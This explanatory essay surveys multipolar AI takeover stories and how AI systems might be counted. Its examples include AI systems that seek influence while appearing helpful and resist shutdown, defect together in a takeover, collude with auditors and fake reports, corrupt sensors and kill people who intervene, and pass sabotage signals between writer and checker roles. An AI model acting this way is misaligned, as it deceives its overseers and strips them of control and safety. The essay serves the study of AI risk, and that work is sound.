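# What multipolar AI failure stories assume about the number, independence and owners of AI systems

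## What are the multipolar failure stories?

Multipolar failure stories describe how many advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, run by competing firms or states, could together cause human extinction or leave people permanently without control of their future. No single machine, company or government is the cause. The best-known stories come from two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, who published them as blog posts between 2019 and 2021. They wrote them as fiction, one with a day-by-day calendar, but meant them as arguments about what could go wrong and why. Some of the premises concern what AI systems would want and what they could do. Others are structural assumptions about how many AI systems there are, how independently they behave, and who owns them.

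Multipolar failure stories are part of a wider category that policy documents call loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for situations where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Loss of control can be active, when AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, or passive, when people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also allows for scenarios with one AI system or many, and it includes gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems slowly accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, with some thinking it implausible and others taking even human extinction seriously.

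### The basic terms

A world is multipolar when several AI systems, or several actors equipped with AI, hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. It is unipolar when one system or actor can overrule all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older term for the unipolar case is "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic as well as a machine or a tyrant. On Bostrom's broad reading, a world of separate agents who had all come to hold fundamentally the same values would also qualify, so counting the agents does not settle whether a world is unipolar.

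An AI system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls a system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who mistakenly buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because they are trying to do what the employer wants. Since the definition concerns motives, more knowledge would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned, and an aligned assistant can still do harm by accident.

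Alignment can fail in two ways, and the difference helps tell the stories apart. Developers train a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it towards higher scores. The first kind of failure, usually called goal misspecification or an outer alignment failure, occurs when the score rewards the wrong behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but no better at being correct.

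A system can also end up with a different goal even when the score is right. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) explains that such cases arise because several goals can fit the same training data. As long as the coin never moves, "collect the coin" and "go to where the coin usually is" earn the same score, so nothing in training favours the first over the second. This is called goal misgeneralisation, or an inner alignment failure. The terms "inner" and "outer" come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019). It defines the outer problem as the gap between what the programmers intend and the objective they train on, and the inner problem as the gap between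 that objective and the one a trained system actually pursues, if it has learned to pursue one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) notes that a system can have both problems at once.

### "What failure looks like"

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells a story in two parts. The first is mostly about AI systems that optimize flawed measures of what people want, and the second is about systems that acquire goals of their own.

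Part I starts from the fact that some goals are easy to measure over short periods and others are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever ones work. But no quick measurement shows whether someone has helped Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice. Similarly, a drop in reported crime is easier to measure than crime prevented, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies against a measurable target, so it helps more with the goals that are easy to measure.

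People in the story know this and do their best with proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about, which they set AI systems to improve. The proxies work well enough for a time, then stop tracking what they stood for. Profit is the measure of the value companies deliver, but companies eventually earn much of it by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Investors own shares in ever more profitable firms, but their advisers only manipulate them into thinking their money has affected the world. Police forces drive down complaints by suppressing them. Legislation appears to solve problems but ends up making them harder for anyone to perceive.

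At first people patch these failures with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions. As the world grows more complex, patching becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand it over to trial and error as well, with its own measurable target. Large attempts at reform then run into opposition from millions of automated systems, each pursuing something simple. A state that slows the process down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a while and reasonable observers can argue that the machines' purposes are no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Human values survive as one force among many, and not a particularly strong one. Christiano calls this process "going out with a whimper".

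Nobody has to die in Part I, so it is a permanent catastrophe only if people can't turn back. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives five mechanisms that could stop them. Each actor loses out by giving up AI alone; influential people profit and lobby against change; it stays unclear whether the situation is bad; society comes to depend on the systems; and eventually the systems resist correction. Clarke finds most of these in the British colonisation of New Zealand. Individual Māori chiefs needed guns because other chiefs had them, and trade with the British made them better off at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war.

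Part II concerns influence-seeking systems, which are AI systems that try to gain or keep power because it helps them reach whatever goals their training gave them. Training searches through an enormous number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. If the search finds a system that wants influence and understands its situation, that system will also score well, because good performance gets it deployed and trusted. High scores therefore do not distinguish it from a system that only wants to do its job.

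Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He worries because a wide range of goals would lead a system to seek influence, and the intended goal is only a narrow part of the possible range. But training changes a system gradually, so it may acquire roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to be useful. He thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. It would then be hard to remove, because giving more power to systems that seem nice also rewards influence-seekers for seeming nice. People could build automated detectors, which he likens to immune systems, but the detectors are AI systems too, and training could also make them seek influence.

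Early in the story, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful by earning money for their owners, giving sensible policy advice and trying to make people happy. Now and then one fails badly: an automated company takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system seizes resources and tries to prevent its own shutdown. People deal with these incidents, but if they handle the small ones well, they may never see a medium-sized one, which might have frightened them into a larger response. Meanwhile, people come to depend on automated systems so heavily that they could not recover if many failed together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. At that point, a system that had behaved well to avoid losing its position has more to gain from holding power after a breakdown than from cooperating beforehand.

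The breakdown, called "going out with a bang", probably comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems respond badly to the shock and make it worse. The larger disturbance pushes other systems further from their training conditions, so they begin to fail too, and frightened people cause further failures. Ordinary disasters also cascade, but this one leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably cannot get rid of. In a quieter variant, military leaders give an order, nothing happens, and they discover that any response they could make depends on the same unresponsive machinery.

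In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) explained why many AI systems might turn against humans at once by comparing the situation to a revolt or a coup. A single misbehaving system among many is generally not a great problem, because others will oppose it, flag it or help people correct it. Joining a takeover therefore makes sense for each system only if the rest will join. That leaves two stable situations, one in which every system behaves because it expects the others to, and one in which every system defects for the same reason. A war could move the world from the first to the second, as could a few early defections if they persuade other systems that human control is already failing. He put the plausibility of such outcomes in the tens of percent rather than calling them very likely.

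### "Another (outer) alignment failure story"

Two years after the original post, Christiano (2021) wrote *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a more detailed version of the first kind of failure, in which AI systems keep pursuing roughly what training rewarded. He says that alignment is somewhat harder in this story than he expects, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

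AI systems begin by running factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. They design the robots, write the code, and direct investment using audits by other AI systems. Defence contractors use them to design drones. The American defence establishment is unsure what a war would now look like, and its main priority is for the boom to go as fast in the United States as in China. Soon nobody can evaluate a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so people judge by results, such as Amazon paying its shareholders and American cities staying safe in war games.

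Things sometimes go wrong. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter based on revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, the defending drones corrupt the communications so that everything looks fine from outside, then let the enemy take a city. People fix each problem sensibly. They penalise the adviser when the fraud comes to light, audit the auditors, and install so many cameras and other sensors that if a system tampered with one camera, a hundred others would still record it. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that will *later* look bad, which is a real improvement.

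Then drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traceable to an owner, and every city needs automated defences. New regulations make attacks traceable again, although no human understands the surveillance and bookkeeping involved. Treaties between states also work in ways no human understands. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would have to accept military irrelevance, and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this.

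Oversight fails slowly. At first, watchdog systems explain real dangers in terms people can follow, but later people can't distinguish their warnings from false alarms. Ordinary auditing systems report no problem, while systems trained to be more sceptical always report one that they cannot demonstrate. By then, machines have built most of the sensors and the communications network. In the end, they insert flaws into some sensors, destroy others too quickly for anyone to notice, seize the data centres, and replace the data that determine their own scores with an endless supply of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. People would have prevented a disaster that showed up in the forecasts, but no report shows any trace of this one.

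Christiano lists variations on his story. The systems might have arbitrary goals and behave well only to gain power, which would usually bring failure somewhat earlier. Society might be much less competent, in which case AI systems would commit fraud and theft everywhere and civilisation might collapse long before the sensors mattered. He guesses that the world would take between 3 and 30 years to go from slightly strange to transformed, and he centres the story on 3 years, which feels a bit fast to him.

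### The Production Web and the Flash Economy

Critch's stories put less weight on any one system's goals and more on trade. An earlier story of this kind, Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), describes algorithm-run banks lending to algorithm-run companies that sell only to other such companies, so that the economy grows without serving any human purpose.

In the first version of the Production Web, labelled 1a in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can also manage their staff directly and resolve some conflicts. Firms that do not automate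 start to fall behind, so the tools spread through nearly every industry and replace managers, sometimes including chief executives.

The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they increasingly deal with one another. A small economy forms among firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. These automated companies form the "production web", trading with one another until they no longer need or serve people. One of the companies develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the human workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

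Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its sector, but its true objective is a large and opaque set of parameters left over from training in the early boom. Goods become very cheap. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail they relied on. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts cannot help much, because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them. The companies no longer have any reason to appease people. They gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water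 and atmospheric oxygen, until humans die out.

Version 1b swaps the order of events. A coding assistant comes before management software, and engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In version 1c, institutions resist more. Some banks automate and keep the companies' business, while governments demand detailed reports on spending and its benefits to society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then follow or lose significance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. All three versions end the same way. Competitive erosion drives them, meaning that humans gradually lose control because those who hand more decisions to AI outcompete those who hand over fewer.

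In The Flash Economy, version 1d, this takes little more than a year. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and releases free bargaining software so that developers can build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These are programs that make deals in the currency and take a cut. Five are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many can predict and handle human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably. Some run anonymous news sites and leak true information that nudges companies towards doing business with the DAOs. By day 150, the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

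In the second half of the year, one rich DAO buys controlling shares in real estate firms and gives away solar-powered houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by month 12. It gives free cars and yachts to homeowners who might object to falling house prices. A DAO then brokers a deal to abolish nuclear weapons. Armed drones visit some of the hesitant leaders, and the public celebrates the deal. Three DAOs then begin covering the planet with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. To avoid fighting, the three DAOs divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own against the other two. Humans realise what is happening within months, but by then it is too late, and the story ends the same way as the slow ones.

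### A group walking to a restaurant

Critch tells so many versions to draw attention to what stays the same when the details change, which he calls a robust agent-agnostic process. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever walks in front chooses the route and the rest follow, so it hardly matters who that is. Critch adds that anyone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that one person's.

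In the Production Web, the corresponding process is competitive pressure to produce. It favours faster production whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate or fall out of use. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not stop such a process, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society that keeps it going. In another of his examples, two countries deter each other by threatening all-out retaliation. When one country's detection system malfunctions, war follows whether a machine or a misinformed officer launches the response. Better detectors or an end to the standoff would both help.

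Critch still thinks work on individual systems is worthwhile. He sees "many agents destroyed humanity, with none chiefly responsible" and "competitive pressure destroyed humanity" as two descriptions of the same events, much as biology and chemistry both describe the body. The first description suggests giving every system a strong preference against human extinction. The second suggests easing the competition and building more cooperative ways for firms and states to interact. He considers both approaches valuable and arguably necessary. He also points out that some robust processes, such as a well-designed market for regulatory solutions, could protect people.

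In the multipolar stories, AI is already at work across the economy before anything goes badly wrong, and every system has rivals. In the more familiar picture of AI catastrophe, one powerful system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, so aligning or containing that system would avert the danger. There is no sharp line between the two pictures. Christiano writes that the faster AI progresses, the closer his expectations come to the single-system story, with the same basic problems arising inside one laboratory instead of across the world. Critch is sure that a single agency could cover the Earth with self-multiplying factories, but he thinks rivals might be more likely to do it, because competition selects for whoever produces fastest.

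## What does each story assume about the number, independence and owners of AI systems?

Neither Christiano nor Critch lists his structural assumptions, so readers have to gather them from the plots. Critch gives the number of DAOs in the Flash Economy almost month by month, but Christiano never says how many developers built the systems that fail together in Part II of *What failure looks like*.

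The table below covers their five stories and a more recent account, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could slowly lose their influence without any single transformative advance or openly hostile machine. "Measured goals" and "automation cascade" are Parts I and II of *What failure looks like*, and "captured sensors" is *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Plain type marks what a text states, and italics mark what a reader has to infer.

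| Story | Number of systems | Number of developers | Independence | Owners and operators | Competition | What makes the loss irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured goals | Millions | *Any number* | *Separate systems with the same kind of flaw* | Companies, investors, police, lawmakers | Strong: states that slow down fall behind | Human reasoning can no longer compete |
| Automation cascade | Many | *Any number* | Failures are correlated; *systems share flaws or depend on one another* | Private owners, police, governments, armed forces | *Strong: people keep deploying after visible failures* | People cannot recover from a joint failure, and influence-seeking systems remain |
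| Captured sensors | Many, in industry, finance and defence | *Several, in at least two rival states* | Different jobs, one shared aim: no reports of trouble | Companies, cities, armed forces | Strong: a country that stops alone becomes militarily irrelevant | Machines seize sensors and data centres, and stop or kill people who intervene |
| Production Web | *At least one per automated firm*, in nearly every industry | Several competing technology companies | Variants of one published algorithm; *no deal among firms to protect people* | Companies with human boards | Very strong: firms that do not automate fall behind | Facilities are everywhere, well defended and tied to basic needs |
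| Flash Economy | Five DAOs, then dozens; three divide the Earth | One company releases the software, and others build DAOs with it | Shared software; the last three DAOs reach a deal | *Nobody with effective control* | Strong: the last three DAOs race to expand and fortify | As in the Production Web, but within months |
| Gradual disempowerment | *Many* | *Any number* | *Not needed* | *Firms, governments and other institutions* | Current trends and incentives, *strong and lasting* | *People lose the income and influence they would need to reverse course* |

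### Removing one assumption at a time

One way to test whether an assumption matters is to remove it, keep the rest of the story the same, and check whether the ending changes.

Several of these stories would still work with only one AI system. Christiano writes that his worry about influence-seeking holds whether the reasoning happens inside a single computer or across an economy of interacting agents. In the measured-goals story, a single system that ran every police force could still reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them. In the captured-sensors story, a system that ran both the factories and their auditors would not need to collude with anyone. The automation cascade would no longer spread from one system to the next, but a single system that ran everything could fail all at once.

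The Production Web depends more than the Flash Economy on there being many AI systems. If one system made the decisions in every firm, boards would have no faster rival to worry about, and so much less reason to hand over the next decision. The Flash Economy would have the same factories and the same ending with a single DAO, but it would then be a unipolar story.

The Production Web story depends on competition among the firms that use AI, but it would work without competition among AI developers. Suppose one vendor sold management software to every firm in the story. The firms would still compete with one another, so their managers would still buy the software, and the story would be almost unchanged. The main difference is that the vendor could alter or withdraw the product everywhere at once, if it noticed the problem and was willing to lose the revenue.

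The same is true of gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI catastrophes by type, classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk because no single agent or defining event causes it. In its example, AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to survive. This could happen with a single AI system, since all the employers could rent the same one, but it requires many employers who each save money by replacing people.

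If one owner held all the firms in the Production Web, that owner could slow down automation without losing customers to anyone, so the pressure that drives the story would disappear. The owner would have to be worldwide, because in version 1c countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and a national monopoly would still face competition from abroad. Even a worldwide owner might not be safe, because the firms' true objectives are opaque, and the owner could be pleased with the reports for years without knowing what the factories were for. The story would then become one of Christiano's. Critch and Christiano disagree mainly about whether competition could ruin people even if each firm's AI served its owner well.

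Ownership is vaguer in the Flash Economy. Developers build DAOs with CoinMart's free software, but Critch does not say who, if anyone, could switch one off. If every DAO had an owner who could switch it off, the story would be harder to believe but still possible. Owners might leave their DAOs running because they are getting rich, their neighbours are getting free houses, and dozens of other DAOs would take over the business of any that was switched off.

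This story depends more on CoinMart sharing its bargaining software than on who owns it. If CoinMart had kept the software to itself, it would have been the only company with software that could learn to predict the stock market and other human institutions. The company, or its software, might have overtaken everyone before a rival could copy the idea. Clarke and Martin argued in 2021 that one group will monopolise the breakthrough unless it leaks or its makers share it. Critch's plot meets this condition, because CoinMart wants many people to use its currency and so has a commercial reason to give the software away. But the condition is easy to overlook, and a company with such valuable technology would have strong reasons to sell access and keep the code secret. The Production Web also begins with a published algorithm, but it unfolds over years, so competitors would have time to reinvent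 the algorithm if a company kept it secret.

The automation cascade is the best test of how much independence between AI systems would help. If different developers had trained the systems on different data, so that they had no flaws in common, a shock that broke one would be less likely to break the others directly. But in Christiano's cascade, each failure also causes a disturbance that can make other systems fail, even unrelated ones, if they depend on one another closely enough. For example, a failure in a power company's AI could disrupt a hospital's AI even if the two systems were nothing alike.

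However, the aftermath would be different if the systems were unrelated. The cascade is a permanent loss because influence-seeking systems hold on to power afterwards. Systems with nothing in common would each have to choose whether to side with the other machines or with people, and some might do better by helping to restore order. So the breakdown is still fairly plausible if the systems are unrelated, but the takeover is less likely.

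The last column is irreversibility, and without it most of the stories describe a bad period from which people eventually recover. If people could still run power grids and hospitals by hand, they might recover from the cascade as they would from a very large accident. Christiano finds it hard to see how they could manage this without a large, deliberate effort to depend less on brittle machines, which might be very expensive. In the captured-sensors story, people might at least see that something was wrong if they had one network of cameras that machines had neither built nor maintained. In the job-loss version of gradual disempowerment, people who kept an income from some other source would not reach the final step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* therefore sees much of the remedy in managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's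 needs are met.

### Why slow stories need stronger competition

The competition column shows why people in these stories keep going after they have seen warnings. Clarke and Martin examined this in two posts in 2021, comparing seven stories of AI takeover: the five by Christiano and Critch, one in which a single system suddenly leaps ahead of a world much like today's, and one in which a single project slowly pulls away from its rivals.

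In the first post, Clarke and Martin could tell the stories apart with three variables: how suddenly AI abilities jump, whether one system or many take over, and whether the alignment failure is outer or inner. They also listed how similar the systems are and how well they cooperate, but left the effects of both for later work.

The second post added four more variables:

- the decisions people must get wrong for the takeover to happen
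- the strength of the competitive pressure to deploy AI
- the abilities the systems need in order to take over
- how far people can correct misbehaviour with piecemeal fixes, which Clarke and Martin called the "hackability" of alignment

Slow stories need stronger competitive pressure than fast ones, but weaker takeover abilities. In the fastest stories, nobody has time to respond, so it hardly matters how strongly firms or states are competing once the system is out. But the system has to start with almost nothing and defeat everyone else. In a slow story, competition explains why people keep deploying the technology after watching accidents happen for years. The systems can be less formidable because people have already given them factories, money and drones. In the measured-goals story, they need no ability to take over, since people hand over control bit by bit.

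The slow stories also differ in how much pressure they need. Clarke and Martin thought the Production Web needs a great deal, because the process continues for years while people can see they are losing control. The automation cascade also needs strong pressure, since its early warnings involve theft and seized resources, which are harder to ignore than bad accounting. The measured-goals story needs less, because little goes visibly wrong. Clarke and Martin's two posts disagree about the captured-sensors story. The first says it needs somewhat more pressure than the measured-goals story, because there are more accidents to ignore, while the second says it needs less, because people put so much effort into repairs. Both readings fit Christiano's text, so any such ranking involves a fair amount of guesswork.

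The slow stories assume that piecemeal fixes work on weaker systems, so people trust the results and hand over more. The same methods then fail on stronger systems, which makes the disaster possible. If the fixes never worked, a string of early accidents might frighten people into stopping before then.

Clarke and Martin offered two comparisons for judging whether such strong competitive pressure is plausible. Nuclear powers did not use their weapons in every war where they might have gained a temporary advantage, which suggests that people hold back when a danger is plain. Climate change suggests the opposite, because countries still haven't solved it even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. Which comparison fits better depends partly on how soon the harm follows the profit, and on whether it falls on those who made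 the profit or on everyone. By that standard, the Production Web looks more like climate change than the cascade does, at least once automated systems in the cascade have started seizing property. The cascade's assumption about competition is therefore harder to defend.

A reviewer of Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* objected that nearly all its scenarios assume that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to automation. The reviewer thought more detailed scenarios could account for most of these factors. Events could then unfold more slowly, which would give people longer to react.

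*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. The Production Web makes much the same assumption, since its firms keep acquiring better software. A long halt would give boards and governments a chance to work out what they had already handed over to AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* is less exposed to this objection than it might seem, because it needs only incremental progress, though that could stop too.

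### Failed bargains and joint action

Two of the stories make nearly opposite assumptions about how AI systems treat one another. The Production Web works only if the firms cannot make or enforce a deal to leave enough farmland, water and oxygen for people. If they all kept such a deal, no firm would fall behind the others, and the owners of every firm would live.

The automation cascade is easiest when systems act together. Christiano argued in his 2023 talk that each system has reason to turn on people only if it expects the others to join. Clarke and Martin had already noted that people would lose control earlier if the systems happened to learn similar goals or were good at cooperating, because systems that could pool their resources would each need less ability.

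A finding about how easily AI systems from different companies cooperate can't support both stories. If researchers found that the systems cooperate easily, the cascade would become more likely, because a system considering turning on people could expect others to join it. The Production Web would become less likely, because the systems negotiating for each firm could also agree to protect people. If researchers found that the systems were too different or too distrustful to make deals, the cascade would become less likely and the Production Web more likely.

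The conflict is only partial. Firms in the Production Web constantly cooperate by trading with one another, and the last three DAOs in the Flash Economy divide up the planet without a war. But neither story has an agreement that includes people. Critch's explanation is that simple aims such as production are easier to bargain over than complicated ones such as human values. If he is right, the same systems could be good at acting together against people and bad at agreeing to protect them, so both stories could be likely at once. This claim is much more specific than the claim that AI systems cooperate well or badly, and it needs its own evidence.

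AI systems can also be similar in several ways. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that advanced systems will probably resemble one another in whether they are aligned. But systems that make the same mistakes may have different goals, and even those with the same goals may compete. For example, two copies of a program that each try to enrich their own firm have identical training but opposed interests. Evidence of shared errors therefore supports the accidental part of the cascade, where many systems break down together, much more than a coordinated revolt.

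People might still be in danger if AI systems could not cooperate at all. Poor cooperation makes a joint revolt less likely, but in two scenarios it also starts a war. Clarke and Martin sketched a "failed Production Web" in which automated firms constantly try to defraud one another, then attack one another physically, killing people as a side effect. In another variant, military systems serve their own governments faithfully but misjudge their opponents and commit themselves to wars that their operators cannot call off.

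## What counts as one AI system?

Predicting whether AI systems will fail together or make deals with one another is hard without first deciding what counts as one system. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 with slow internet. The owner lets a Claude assistant improve the connection, and it makes seventeen copies of itself. Some copies measure the network, while others consult a service built on GPT. A group of cheap Qwen agents probes the router, and the family's Alexa coordinates with the rest. Three months later, the FBI visits because the home network has been connecting through nearby access points, including a defence contractor's, which is a crime. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude agent that approved one of the routes.

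If all the software working on a shared task counts as one AI system, the household used one. If every running copy counts separately, the copies of Claude alone make eighteen. Counting by developer gives at least four, and counting by underlying model might give only three, because today's Alexa runs on a custom version of Claude. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) criticizes how easily people now speak of "several AIs" without settling where one ends and the next begins.

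The best way to count AI systems depends on the purpose. A lawyer deciding whom to sue needs to know who legally owns a system. An engineer who has found a dangerous bug needs to know which other systems have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The multipolar stories raise both questions, as well as which systems can coordinate and what someone could switch off.

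### Instances and conversations

The smallest useful unit is the instance, one running copy of a model with its own conversation or task. Counting instances shows how much work AI systems can do at once and how many copies could take part in a revolt. An instance is the easiest unit to switch off, though this achieves little if an identical one can replace it a second later.

An instance is not a particular machine. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, a provider may process one message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, and one chip may handle several conversations at once. Unplugging a server could therefore interrupt many conversations without ending any of them.

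The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) concludes in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user is talking to a thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. Chalmers chooses the thread over the single instance because a provider can switch models in the middle of a conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons for longer. On his view, the user is still talking to the same thing after the switch. He rejects the model itself as the answer because it is an abstract mathematical function that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. The hardware is also unsuitable because it keeps changing.

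Beckmann and Butlin reply that a change of model introduces a new mind. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and at each step it uses internal results it stored during earlier steps. These can contain information that is not yet in the text. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", they found that the model had represented the word "rabbit" before starting the line, and that this influenced the words that followed. A different model cannot use those stored results. It has to reread the transcript and compute its own, so if it took over after the first two words of the line, it might end with "habit" instead. When the *same* model moves to another server, it usually rereads the transcript too, but it recreates almost exactly the same results.

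Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, doubts that anything persists even in that case, because he thinks a transcript and a similar set of weights are too weak a link between one step and the next. The rabbit is a good answer to him, since the link clearly contains more than the transcript, but it doesn't show how much more a mind would need. By contrast, *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters emerge from the exchange between user and model, and suggests that one might survive a switch between two models with similar enough dispositions.

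This dispute matters in practice when an operator swaps the model halfway through a long task. The second model can use anything the first wrote down, but an intention the first never wrote down is probably lost. The thread is therefore a sensible unit for tracking a task or a promise, and the virtual instance is a better one for tracking a hidden plan. Swapping models occasionally might disrupt such plans, unless the new model would form the same plan.

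### Groups that share a memory

Many agents also keep notes outside the conversation, where other agents can read them. The safety organisation Redwood Research includes shared memory in its list of *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*. Instances that read and write the same notes have common knowledge and can plan together more easily. If a model stops learning after training, these notes may be the main place where its goals can develop. But *Autoreflection* (2026) observes that two agents with identical weights can diverge because they read different files.

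Instances can also share the internal results of a computation. In one of Redwood's examples, a model writes some code and is then told to check it for security flaws. If both steps happen in one continuous context, the checker has access to everything the writer computed, which might include a signal that it is time to sabotage the work. The operator can prevent this by putting a new instruction at the start of the checker's context, because the model then has to recompute everything after it. Both set-ups use the same weights, but the second removes one way for the two roles to collude.

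Training can also lead models with different weights to pursue a joint result. For example, developers could have Claude and GPT take turns in a game and reward them as a single player. Conversely, developers could train one model to play three characters with separate rewards, and one character would have no direct reason to help another. A shared memory or reward may therefore be a better guide than the model's name to which systems can coordinate.

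### Fine-tunes, weights and families

Whether AI instances share a flaw depends mostly on their weights. Instances with identical weights share all their built-in flaws, and an attack that works on one will usually work on the others. It is less clear whether a fine-tuned model counts as a different model. The Redwood list gives a strict standard, by which any difference in weights makes a different model, and a looser one, by which models differ only if they come from separate runs of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The looser standard is often safer, because if one model is secretly working against its developers, another with the same training history is more likely to be doing so too. The two may have similar goals, and they may find it easier to pass each other hidden messages. Whether models from different pretraining runs also fail together is an empirical question.

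A fine-tuned model can end up with very different aims from the original. After researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to give violent and anti-human answers to questions unrelated to programming. A version trained on secure code did not. Beckmann and Butlin take this and related findings as evidence that models contain a few stable personas, or characters with fairly consistent values, which training or prompting can bring out.

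This suggests two more ways to count. One treats each stretch of a conversation under a single persona as a separate mind. The other groups all the stretches, across conversations, where the same model has the same persona. Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence as preliminary. If the second way is right, a model with a million instances might amount to two units, a large helpful one and a small malicious one, and someone worried about a revolt should count the malicious instances.

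A model family can contain many fine-tunes and several generations. Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, compares AI systems with Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that share one root system. A logger could reasonably count 47,000 trees, since felling one leaves the others standing, while someone studying a root disease could reasonably count one. Kulveit thinks a conversation, a model and a continually updated family can each reasonably count as an individual AI.

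He worries most about safety plans that set AI systems against one another, because game theory's predictions depend on who the players are. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fence. Staging a fight is easy, but having a real one is very hard because each hand has too much information about the other. He also thinks similar AI systems could coordinate without exchanging messages. If a system expects others like it to reason as it does, it can treat its own choice as evidence of theirs. The family would then count as one unit for coordination as well as for shared flaws.

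The toothpick comparison doesn't quite establish this, because two hands share a brain that knows what both are about to do, whereas two instances in separate conversations share only their weights. The comparison fits a group with a common memory much better than a whole family. Kulveit goes further and suggests that all frontier systems might sometimes act like one loose group, as European colonisers did when they transformed whole continents through shared beliefs and incentives, without a common plan. But the colonial powers also fought one another for centuries, so even if he is right, AI systems could still be rivals.

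### Developers and legal owners

Developers are the unit to count when asking who could switch off many systems at once. A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw or retrain a whole family of models, but a developer cannot do this to weights that other people have already downloaded.

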